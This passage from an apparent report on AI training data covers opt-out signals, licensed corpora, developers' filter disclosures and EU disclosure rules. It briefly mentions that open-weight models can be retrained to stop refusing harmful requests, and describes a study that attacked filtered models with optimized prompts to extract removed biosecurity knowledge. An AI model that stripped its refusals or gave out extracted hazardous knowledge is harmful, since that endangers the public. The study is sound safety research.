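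Restricted text rose from about 1% of these corpora in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. For news sites among the largest sources, the share rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that owners could block. Before that, an owner who objected only to AI training had no obvious way to say so, and Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier lack of restrictions as consent.

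A more recent count by Lawenda (2026), *Who sets the consent signal?*, gives much lower figures. Lawenda checked 3.4 million working websites in five European countries in October 2026, and the share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda counted sites, most of them small, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted text, much of which comes from big publishers, so the lower figures don't mean that owners have changed their minds. Popular sites in Lawenda's data opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the others.

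| What researchers counted | When | Share that objected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading news sites in ten countries (objecting to OpenAI) | End of 2023 | 48% |
| Text from the largest sites in three corpora | April 2024 | 20–33% |
| All text in those corpora | April 2024 | 5–7% |
| Websites in five European countries | October 2026 | 0.7–3.8% |

Lawenda also looked at who had written each opt-out, and often it was not the owner. Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for its customers, accounts for 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech data and 70% in the Slovak data. It seems to have added the line to its customers' sites in August or September 2026. When a company switches an opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites have one, compared with at most 2.1% when customers must switch it on themselves.

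Most small owners have therefore probably never decided whether to opt out, whichever signal their site sends. The owners of a Czech shop that opts out and a German shop that doesn't may have the same views. Whether a default counts as the owner's choice under EU law is unsettled.

Respecting these signals also changes the mix of material left to train on. Lawenda cites a study of news sites with a robots.txt file, in which 60% of reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. A developer who honoured every opt-out would therefore lose a much larger share of reliable journalism than of misinformation, and would need another filter to correct the imbalance.

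### Honouring an objection after the copy exists

A page that Common Crawl saved before the site's owner objected stays in the archive. *Apertus*, from a Swiss team, corrected for this by collecting robots.txt files in January 2025 and removing pages from sites whose owners objected, including pages crawled years earlier. This removed a larger share of the English text than of the text in other languages. The corpus still had 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters.

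The approach cannot help an owner who objected in February 2025, and it does not catch copies on other websites. The team therefore also changed the training itself, using the Goldfish objective. This method skips some tokens when correcting the model, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. In the team's tests, this kept the model from reproducing verbatim texts it had trained on up to 128 times.

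In 2022 BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released The Stack, a corpus of permissively licensed computer code. A programmer could enter a username from the code-sharing site GitHub, see which of her projects the corpus contained, and ask for their removal. BigCode left these projects out of later versions, and anyone who downloaded The Stack had to agree to switch to the latest usable version.

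This let the programmer make the request herself, whereas a robots.txt request would have had to come from GitHub. But she had to know that the tool existed, and searching for her username would not find code that somebody else had copied into another project. Removing her code also did not change models that had already trained on it. BigCode later relaxed its licence rule, and the second version of The Stack includes code with no licence.

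### What honouring opt-outs costs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much performance a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value, and removed every page from sites that banned any AI crawler on their list in January 2025. This cut 8% of the tokens. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the full corpus and one on the reduced version.

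Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the other 42.8, which is no real difference. The team then also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, to see what would happen if they all opted out, and the average was 42.6. Other websites had repeated much of the publishers' information, so this result doesn't show that their articles are worth little to developers. Even after the first removal, 0.27% of the remaining documents shared a long passage with the New York Times, compared with 0.35% before.

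Medicine was different. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical sites. Adding those sites raised its score on a test about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. The biomedical research score did not improve in a much shorter training run. The gap is small, but it makes sense that specialist journals are harder to replace than news reports.

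The model trained on permitted text also recited shorter passages from New York Times articles, with the longest about 8% shorter on average. It answered slightly fewer questions about the articles correctly too (27.5% instead of 28.9%), which suggests that owners who withhold their text to prevent copying will usually keep some of its facts out of the model as well.

Both models in the main comparison trained on 100 billion tokens, so the test measures the effect of changing the mixture of text but not the effect of having less of it. The missing 8% would matter more to a company that wants to train on everything it can find. Fan and colleagues also say they do not know whether the gap grows with larger models or as more owners opt out.

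### A common signal for training

Many of the problems with robots.txt arise because it names crawlers instead of purposes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a group in early 2025 to fix this. The group has been working on a list of defined purposes and a way to attach an owner's preferences to a website. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 and has missed that one too. The August 2026 version of the definitions, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary*, states that the group has not agreed on any part of it.

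Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has come close to agreeing on what counts as AI training. It has made some progress on search but is still arguing about other uses, such as a model reading a page to answer a question. Even a finished standard would leave enforcement to others, because the group's instructions exclude technical enforcement and audits.

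On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, published *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which keeps the format of robots.txt but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would go. A site owner writes `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` and lists beneath it the parts of the site that developers may not use for training. Existing crawlers can already read this format. Officially the document is just a proposal that anyone could have submitted, but the signal could become a standard in practice because Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to respect it.

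The signal governs what developers do with a page, not whether crawlers may visit it. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that no existing robots.txt file contains it, and that a ban on all crawlers would not count as opting out. An owner who banned GPTBot in 2023 would have to add the new lines as well. Google will also treat those lines as a refusal to let its Gemini app draw on the site when it answers questions, while Microsoft has a separate setting for that.

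In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports two main complaints from publishers. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, objects that training remains allowed unless an owner refuses. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for websites, notes that the four companies have not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying text from other firms that scrape the web. Bannister's point is more practical, because a developer could respect the opt-out signal on its own crawls and still get the same page from somebody who had ignored it.

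### Choosing sources before collecting text

BigScience tried not to depend on whatever a crawler found. For ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus behind its 2022 model BLOOM, participants who knew the languages chose and documented the sources of about 62% of the text. Native speakers helped filter the other 38%, which came from a corpus based on Common Crawl.

ROOTS gave speakers of 46 languages a say in which texts represented them, which a robots.txt file cannot do. But it left open whether the texts' owners had agreed, since a Vietnamese speaker who recommends a newspaper, for example, does not own it.

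For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues accepted only text in the public domain or under an open licence. They included Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or credit and the same licence on any adaptation, and excluded licences that forbid commercial use or changes. The dataset contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including US government documents, patents, court decisions, research papers, computer code and books published before 1929.

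Much of the work went into checking whether the licences were valid. People often repost a work they do not own and put an open licence on it, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". A developer who trusts the label would train on the work without its owner's permission. The team left out entire collections whose labels it could not trust, including a large index of research papers and an existing set of YouTube transcripts. It instead picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos.

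For ordinary web pages, the team used software to search 52 Common Crawl archives for Creative Commons labels. Because a label might apply to just one photograph on a page, they checked the 1,000 sites with the most text by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. Similarly, the open licences on FineWeb and Dolma cover the collections but not the pages inside them. *Dynaword* (2025) reports that datasets with permissive licences but copyrighted contents are not uncommon on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets.

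The team admits that its data probably includes some mislabelled text. For example, a US government report is in the public domain but may quote a novel that isn't.

### How the licensed models compare

To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained several small models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed corpora on every test. It also beat a model trained on the original Pile, which includes pirated books, on all but two. A model trained on FineWeb, which consists of unlicensed web pages, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model was ahead on questions about science and scholarship but clearly behind on common sense.

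The team then trained two larger Comma models, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, outperformed older models of the same size and compute budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at writing code. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly matched Llama 2. These results counter developers' frequent claim that nobody could train a useful model on licensed text alone.

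But the models it matched came out in 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better on most of the tests after training on 36 trillion tokens, far more than the Common Pile can supply. Even for the 2-trillion-token model, the team had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. Training only on permitted material therefore limits the quantity of data more than its quality. Nobody has a licensed corpus of 36 trillion tokens, so no public experiment shows how a model trained on one would perform.

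The largest single openly licensed corpus is probably Common Corpus, with about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two small models trained on it were comparable to others of their size. Kandpal and colleagues criticize the corpus for not recording a licence for every document and for using the index of research papers that they themselves had rejected. Common Corpus was also among the corpora that the Common Pile beat, but the tests were in English, which favoured the Common Pile because Common Corpus contains much less English.

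A developer could also pay for text that is not openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a typical corpus would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

### What a licence leaves open

An open licence permits training, but it does not show that the author had training in mind. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this, while noting that most such licences cover uses that nobody has invented yet. One of their sources is Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users must accept an open licence to post. When its best-known site, Stack Overflow, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to delete their answers in protest, and Stack Overflow restored them. Those users had given legal permission years earlier, but they had not consented in any ordinary sense.

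Many of these licences also require credit. A developer can easily list its sources when it shares a corpus, but it cannot tell which of a billion documents a model learned a particular answer from. Researchers are still working on ways to trace this. If a court decided that a model's answers must carry credit, even developers that use only permitted material would struggle to comply.

Text that developers have permission to use can still be unsafe or unfair. *Dred Scott v. Sandford* is in the public domain, like other US court decisions, and so are many books from before 1929 that describe colonized peoples with contempt. Kandpal and colleagues ran the same toxicity classifiers that were used for Dolma, so a corpus of permitted text has the same filtering problems as any other.

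The text that people release for reuse is also unrepresentative of what they write. It includes a lot of patents, legislation and scientific writing, but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that this explains why models trained on the Common Pile do poorly on tests of common sense.

Speakers of smaller languages may lose the most. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) collects 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources. It is the largest such collection in one of the world's best-resourced languages, yet it is only about 1% of the size of the Apertus corpus. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other pretraining corpus contained. The corpus prioritizes Dutch but also includes 207 billion tokens of English, nearly six times as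 much.

Opt-outs have the opposite effect, since Apertus lost more English text than other text by honouring them. A developer that wants to serve Dutch or Slovak speakers well has a reason to prefer an opt-out policy, even if it thinks permission-first is fairer to authors. Neither policy is neutral, because the people who gain from a better Slovak model are mostly not the people whose text it uses.

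### Text written by other models

Kandpal and colleagues left out text written by language models. Nobody has established whether a developer can put an open licence on the output of a model that was itself trained on unlicensed text. They did use an OpenAI model to transcribe the YouTube videos, but the words in those transcripts were the speakers'.

Many other developers train on model-written text, such as web pages they have had a model rewrite. It is unclear whose permission they need. In the US, copyright protects only works with a human author, so a chatbot's unedited answer usually has no owner. OpenAI and Anthropic instead rely on contracts, which restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competing one. But a contract binds only those who accept it. If a customer posts a chatbot's answer on her blog and a crawler collects it, the crawler's operator has not accepted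 the contract and probably cannot tell that a model wrote the page.

The dispute is sharper over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

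American developers argue that anyone may learn from text on the public web, and some website owners will see a double standard when the same companies object to others learning from their models. The companies can point to a real legal difference, since a customer who signs up for a service has accepted its terms, while a visitor to a public page often has not. But about half of the text in the corpora that Longpre and colleagues studied came from sites whose terms also restricted its use, and crawlers collected it anyway.

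A developer who wants clear permission can use a model whose licence allows training on its outputs, such as DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025. But if the US accusation is correct and applies to R1, DeepSeek granted rights to text derived partly from a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms. That would closely resemble the licence laundering that Kandpal and colleagues tried to keep out of the Common Pile, and a developer who downloads R1 cannot check whether it happened.

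## What do the large developers' own data policies say?

Anyone who builds on another company's model depends on what that company publishes about its training data. Large developers describe their data in technical reports, in model cards (which some call system cards) and on web pages about their crawlers. A system card can run to more than 200 pages but often covers pretraining data in a single paragraph.

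### What a typical passage contains

Gemma 4 is a family of models that Google lets anyone download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists web documents, code, images and audio as pretraining data, with a cut-off date of January 2025. In the same passage, one sentence explains that the team filtered the data to remove benchmark questions, reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and make the model less likely to recite its training text. A later section adds that the team removed "certain personal information and other sensitive data".

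The team doesn't define any of these terms. It lists five kinds of output that Google's policies forbid, including hate speech and sexually explicit content, but doesn't say whether it used the same list to choose which documents to remove. Criteria for outputs and for training documents could differ a great deal, since a history of lynching may quote hate speech, and a model could learn about that speech without repeating it. The team describes its engineering much more exactly, and reports that it trained the largest model on 10,240 chips.

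Readers can't tell from this description whether Google would have kept the nurse's forum post. Her patient's medical details might count as "certain personal information", and the drug amounts might count as unsafe.

OpenAI's system cards have become briefer about training data, in line with the survey finding that reports have grown vaguer. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) named four kinds of material that the company's classifiers screened for: child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the training data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering that, among other things, reduces personal information. The card also reports alignment improvements that include changes to "the composition of our pre-training data", but does not describe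 the changes. If they resemble those that Tice and colleagues tested on much smaller models, the details would be valuable to safety researchers.

Anthropic names its filtering methods but doesn't specify what content they target. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models as training data. The filtering methods include "deduplication and classification", but a classifier could be for spam, pornography or weapons information. Anthropic's researchers have published an experiment on filtering out weapons knowledge, but the card's passage on training data doesn't state whether Anthropic used such a filter for Fable 5.1.

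Meta was somewhat more specific in its 2024 report on Llama 3. It removed websites that were known to carry adult content, contained a lot of personal information, or were ranked as harmful under "a variety of Meta safety standards", which it did not publish.

In its 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had removed "contentious content", such as values influenced by regional cultures, from its pretraining data so that the model would not take sides. The model then did worse on a set of moral questions based mainly on American values, and DeepSeek attributed the low score to the filter. Three annotators who answered the same questions often disagreed with one another and with the official answers. Most companies report less than this about the effects of a filter, but DeepSeek did not explain how it recognized contentious content, so readers can't tell whether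 the filter also removed political criticism.

### Exact about blank pages

Beam is the first model that Reflection, a US start-up, has released for anyone to download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a company can describe its filters in detail. The team started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It then removed near-duplicates, cut the ordinary English text by 68.3% with simple rules, and cut what was left by 55% with a quality classifier.

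The team also explains why it did not apply a widely used set of quality rules to technical pages. The rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science that the team eventually kept, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

For scanned documents, Reflection even publishes error rates. Software that reads a scanned page sometimes gets stuck and repeats a phrase, or invents text for an empty page, so the team built a filter for each fault. The usual measures are:

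precision = pages correctly removed / all pages removed

recall = pages correctly removed / all pages that should go

The blank-page filter had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%. The repetition filter had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%. Each filter removed 0.06% of good pages.

Repetition is rare, so a random sample would have contained too few cases to measure recall. The team therefore checked more of the pages that looked risky, and corrected for this by weighting each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. If, for example, a team checked one in 10 of the risky pages and one in 10,000 of the rest, a faulty page from the first group would count as 10 pages and one from the second as 10,000. The same method would work for harmful text, which is also rare.

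Reflection describes its filtering of harmful text in one paragraph. Automated filters removed or redacted sexual content, sensitive personal information, and other personal data that the team considered unnecessary or "undesirable on integrity grounds". The paragraph contains no definitions or numbers. Reflection reports how often it mistakes a good page for a blank one, but not how often it mistakes a page on sex education for pornography. The company plans to detect individual harms more specifically in future.

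Disagreement about harm could explain the difference, but it doesn't prevent a developer from measuring its filter. The two students in the 2026 audit often disagreed about harm, whereas people agree on whether a page is blank. People also disagree about quality, yet Reflection measured it. It wrote instructions for a language model to judge quality, then tested the model on a small set of hand-picked documents, including some well-written pages on taboo subjects. The model's kappa on this set was 0.82. A developer could similarly define harmful text and measure how well its filter follows that definition, even if critics would have written a different one.

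### The policies side by side

The table combines these passages with what the companies publish about their crawlers. The entry for GPT-6 Astra relies mostly on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law required. The entries for Meta and DeepSeek describe older models. The last column covers only harmful or private text.

| Model | Sources named | What the developer excludes | Method | Opt-outs | Definitions, cut-offs or error rates |
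|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Common Crawl, its own crawl, unnamed partners, users' chats, model-written text | Illegal content, some piracy sites, some personal information | Word rules, fingerprint matching, classifiers | Follows robots.txt rules for GPTBot | None |
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Types of data only | "Unsafe" text, "certain personal information" | Not specified | Owners can use the Google-Extended setting | None |
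| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) | Types of data only | No categories named | Deduplication, classifiers | Follows robots.txt rules for ClaudeBot | None |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Types of data only | Adult sites, "harmful" sites, sites with much personal information | Address blocklists, counts of rude words | Not in the report, but owners can block Meta's crawler by name | None |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | None | "Contentious content" | Not specified | Not mentioned | None |
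| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | Common Crawl, unnamed suppliers | Sexual content, sensitive personal information | Automated filters | Not mentioned in its account of web data | None |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | All | Spam and adult sites, private documents | Published blocklist, language models, written rules | Its own crawler and Common Crawl's follow robots.txt | Rules and code published |

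Companies are most specific about their crawlers. Website owners need a crawler's name to block it, and they can check their server logs to see whether the block worked, but outsiders can't check a toxicity filter this way. Anthropic also says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, does not visit pages that require a password or a CAPTCHA.

Even the crawler policies have gaps. In its legally required summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) promises to respect robots.txt "where appropriate", but doesn't give the exceptions. A forum that blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, could still have its posts reach OpenAI through a public dataset such as Common Crawl. OpenAI partly deals with this by applying objections to GPTBot to public datasets as well, but only where the signals are available for the sites in a dataset.

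### A harm filter published with its reasons

The Allen Institute for AI described a harm filter more fully in its 2024 paper on Dolma, the corpus it used to train its earlier models. The team trained two small classifiers on a public set of labelled forum comments, one to detect hate and the other obscenity. It removed every sentence that scored 0.4 or more on either.

The team had also tried a much lower cut-off, at which the hate filter would have removed 34.9% of the text instead of 7.3%, and the obscenity filter 29.1% instead of 5.5%. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text did better on the team's tests. The team still chose the milder version because it expected the strict one to remove more acceptable text and thought other filters could provide much of the same improvement.

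To remove personal information, Dolma's software searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It masked them in documents that had five or fewer and deleted documents that had more. The team used simple patterns because better tools would have been too slow for so much text.

With these details, a reader can work out what would happen to the nurse's post. It would pass the privacy filter because it contains no phone number or email address, although neighbours could still identify her patient. Anyone could run the two classifiers on the post to see whether it would pass those too. The reader can also object to the rules, for example because they protect phone numbers better than medical histories.

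The institute released Dolma's classifier, which still made errors, such as flagging the sentence about examining a wart. Stranisci and colleagues could discover this error only because the classifier was public. Most of the known errors come from filters that outsiders can run or rebuild, so a company that keeps its filters private avoids this kind of criticism whether or not its filters work better.

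### OpenAI's filter for biological knowledge

OpenAI has been more specific about gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 as its first large language models since GPT-2 that anyone could download. Users can retrain such models to stop refusing harmful requests, which was also the concern behind *Deep Ignorance*.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused the weapons filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Halving is crude, since it reduces harmless and dangerous biology equally and leaves some of both. OpenAI does not name the datasets or explain how it chose them.

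The finished model still contained a lot of biological knowledge. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scored highest among open models on some biosecurity tests, though no model led on all of them. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, scored well enough that OpenAI concluded releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

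These scores do not show that the filter failed, because an unfiltered version might have scored higher. O'Brien and colleagues did compare filtered models with an unfiltered one, including under attacks that used prompts with worked examples or text that software had optimized to extract the missing knowledge. Their models were much weaker than gpt-oss, so a similar comparison from OpenAI would reveal more about models that people might misuse.

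### What the EU Code's signatories promise

The most detailed shared policy is about copyright. The EU AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy but doesn't specify what it should contain. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they have met this requirement. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) warns that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

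Signatories of the Code promise to put their policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make people in the company responsible for it. The Code encourages but doesn't require them to publish a summary. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls this "a fairly loose requirement".

The rules on crawling are stricter. Signatories may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognized as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Culture Action Europe, a network of arts organizations, objects that this seems to excuse non-commercial piracy, and asks whether a site will count only if it is on an official list. The wording supports the second concern, because the promise doesn't cover a new pirate site until a court or authority has recognized it as infringing. The promise also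 concerns web crawling, so it may not cover a developer who downloads a whole pirate library as one file. In both cases the developer would still lack the lawful access that the EU mining exception requires.

OpenAI's practice differs slightly from the Code's wording. It uses a list of piracy markets from the US Trade Representative, a government office, as "a signal" when deciding which sites to leave out, whereas the Code refers to European decisions and requires exclusion.

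Signatories to the Code must obey opt-outs made through robots.txt. They must also follow other machine-readable signals that a standards body has adopted, or that owners widely use and the industry has agreed on in EU-level talks. They have to publish information about their crawlers and let owners subscribe to updates, which should help those who had tried to block Anthropic under names it didn't use. The Code encourages but does not require companies with search engines to ensure that opting out doesn't lower a site's search ranking.

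All of this applies to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. If someone else collected the text independently, as Common Crawl does, the signatory has only its ordinary legal duties. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, which covers the views of lawyers at William Fry, criticizes the lack of safeguards against misuse of such data.

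Signatories also promise to take reasonable technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected text unlawfully. They must name a contact and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders. They must handle these carefully and "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. The chapter sets no fixed deadline and does not oblige a company to pay or remove anything.

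If a signatory's crawler ignored the forum's robots.txt, the nurse could use this procedure to complain as the owner of her post. Disliking the use of her post would not be enough, since complaints must be about a broken commitment. Her patient could not use the procedure, because he owns no rights in the text.

### Who signed

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* describes the first group to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 organizations that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the copyright and transparency duties.

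Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either. The AI Act still applies to any of them that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

Whether a developer has signed does not reliably indicate how much it discloses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed but do not publish definitions for their harm filters, which the copyright chapter does not cover. The Allen Institute has not signed but publishes its filters.

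### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

The fear of lawsuits is well founded. In February 2023 Meta published a list of the sources for its first Llama model, which included Books3. The writers suing in Kadrey v. Meta used that list in their July complaint. Meta's report on Llama 2, published the same month, described its data only as a new mix from public sources. Whether or not the lawsuit was the reason, the legal risk of disclosure was clear. An anti-piracy group likewise found Books3 because EleutherAI had been open about the Pile.

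Secrecy gives only limited protection, because a court can order a developer to reveal its sources. Judge Alsup was able to describe Anthropic's pirate downloads in detail. The fear of lawsuits also explains why companies hide their sources, but not why they would hide a definition of hate speech or a cut-off score, which doesn't reveal whose book is in the corpus. A complete list of excluded websites might reveal sources, since readers could infer which sites remained.

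Open projects deal with the legal risk in different ways. The Common Pile's developers can name their sources because they use only text they believe to be openly licensed or in the public domain. The Allen Institute names its sources even though much of its web text has no open licence. As a non-profit that gives its models away, it may be a less attractive target for lawsuits than a company with billions in revenue, so its example does not show that OpenAI could safely do the same.

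Competition is a good reason to keep quality filters private. Reflection found that training on ordinary web text was about 1.35 times as efficient when its own classifier ranked the text as when a popular public one did. That gain is worth a lot to a company that spends many millions of dollars on training. Reflection published the result and much of the method but described its page parser as proprietary. The Allen Institute released its tools and data, so a rival can copy them.

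Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding details of harm filters. A competitor that copied OpenAI's filter for biological weapons would mainly gain a safer model, which is why the Singapore Consensus suggests sharing such filters. Reflection's report is particularly hard to explain by competition, because it gives pages of detail about the filters that improve the company's model and one paragraph about those that make it safer.

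Companies can also argue that publication would help people misuse what they removed. That is true of the documents themselves and of any list of addresses where a reader could find illegal images. O'Brien and colleagues made this distinction, releasing their code and models but not the removed text. Publishing error rates carries almost no such risk, because knowing that a filter wrongly removes 1% of chemistry pages doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

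Whether to publish cut-offs and classifiers is a harder question, because a spammer or propagandist trying to get text into future corpora could test it against a published filter and reword it until it passed. A company could reduce this risk by publishing its definitions and error rates while keeping the classifier private, or by giving auditors access to it. The Allen Institute accepted the risk and published its classifier.

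Some developers may have little to publish about their filters' error rates. OpenAI said in the GPT-4o card that most of its effective testing and safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot address harms that depend on context. A company that thinks this way may never have paid people to measure how many acceptable pages its filter removes. It could easily say so, and outsiders would then know whether the error rates are secret or were never measured.

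## What must developers disclose, and what do the disclosures show?

Proposals for a standard way to document training data are older than ChatGPT. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues pointed out that even the simplest electronic component comes with a sheet describing its limits and recommended uses. Most datasets came with nothing comparable, so a developer could train on one without knowing that its makers had built it for something else. The team wrote questions about a dataset's whole life, from its makers' motives to its upkeep. Several bear on permissibility, for example:

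- Does the dataset contain confidential or offensive material?
- Did the people it describes know about the collection, and did they consent?
- Can they withdraw their consent?
- Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset?

Gebru and colleagues wanted people to read the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, since having to answer them might change what they collected. But the datasheet doesn't require any particular answers. A developer with billions of web pages can admit that it asked nobody for consent and still have filled in the datasheet correctly.

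Some well-known corpora have datasheets. Google attached one to its 2022 report on the model PaLM, EleutherAI published one for the Pile the same year, and the Allen Institute wrote one for Dolma. The practice never became routine, and Google's report on Gemma 4 has only a short passage about data. Many models also lack model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study in which only 44.2% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face had one.

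Researchers at Stanford have scored companies' openness since 2023. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that companies again tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what properties it has. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to first and second. The team changed its questions in 2025, which may explain some of these changes. A high rank is weak evidence of openness about data, because the Index covers many other subjects. Anthropic, for example, came second of the six without naming the categories of text that its filters remove.

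### What the EU form asks

The EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even free of charge, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

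| Part of the form | What the developer reports | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The model's name and release date, kinds of content, languages, latest data, and total size in one of three ranges | The exact size and the share of each source |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
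| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which media | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and otherwise a general description | All other names |
| Its own crawl | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the largest 10% of domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
| Users' data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other services | The amount |
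| AI-written text | The models that wrote it | The amount |
| Legal safeguards | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content, in general terms | Details of its internal methods |

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, gained its enforcement powers a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. They may leave gaps in these summaries if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

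Some of the gaps in the EU form are large. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion would fall in the same range as a corpus a thousand times smaller. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. By Meta's figures, books made up 85 gigabytes of the roughly 4.7 terabytes used to train its first Llama model, or less than 2%. If all of that data counted as public datasets, the form would have let Meta describe Books3, which was part of the book data, in general terms, and the writers who sued Meta would have had less information to work with.

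The list of large domains covers only pages crawled by the developer or on its behalf. Pages from Common Crawl count as a public dataset, so the developer names the archive but doesn't have to list the websites.

The form also covers very little of what most filters for harmful text remove. Its question about removals concerns material illegal in the EU, such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and unauthorized copies of protected works. Most pornography, insults and virology papers are legal, so a developer can complete the form without mentioning filters for toxicity or weapons knowledge.

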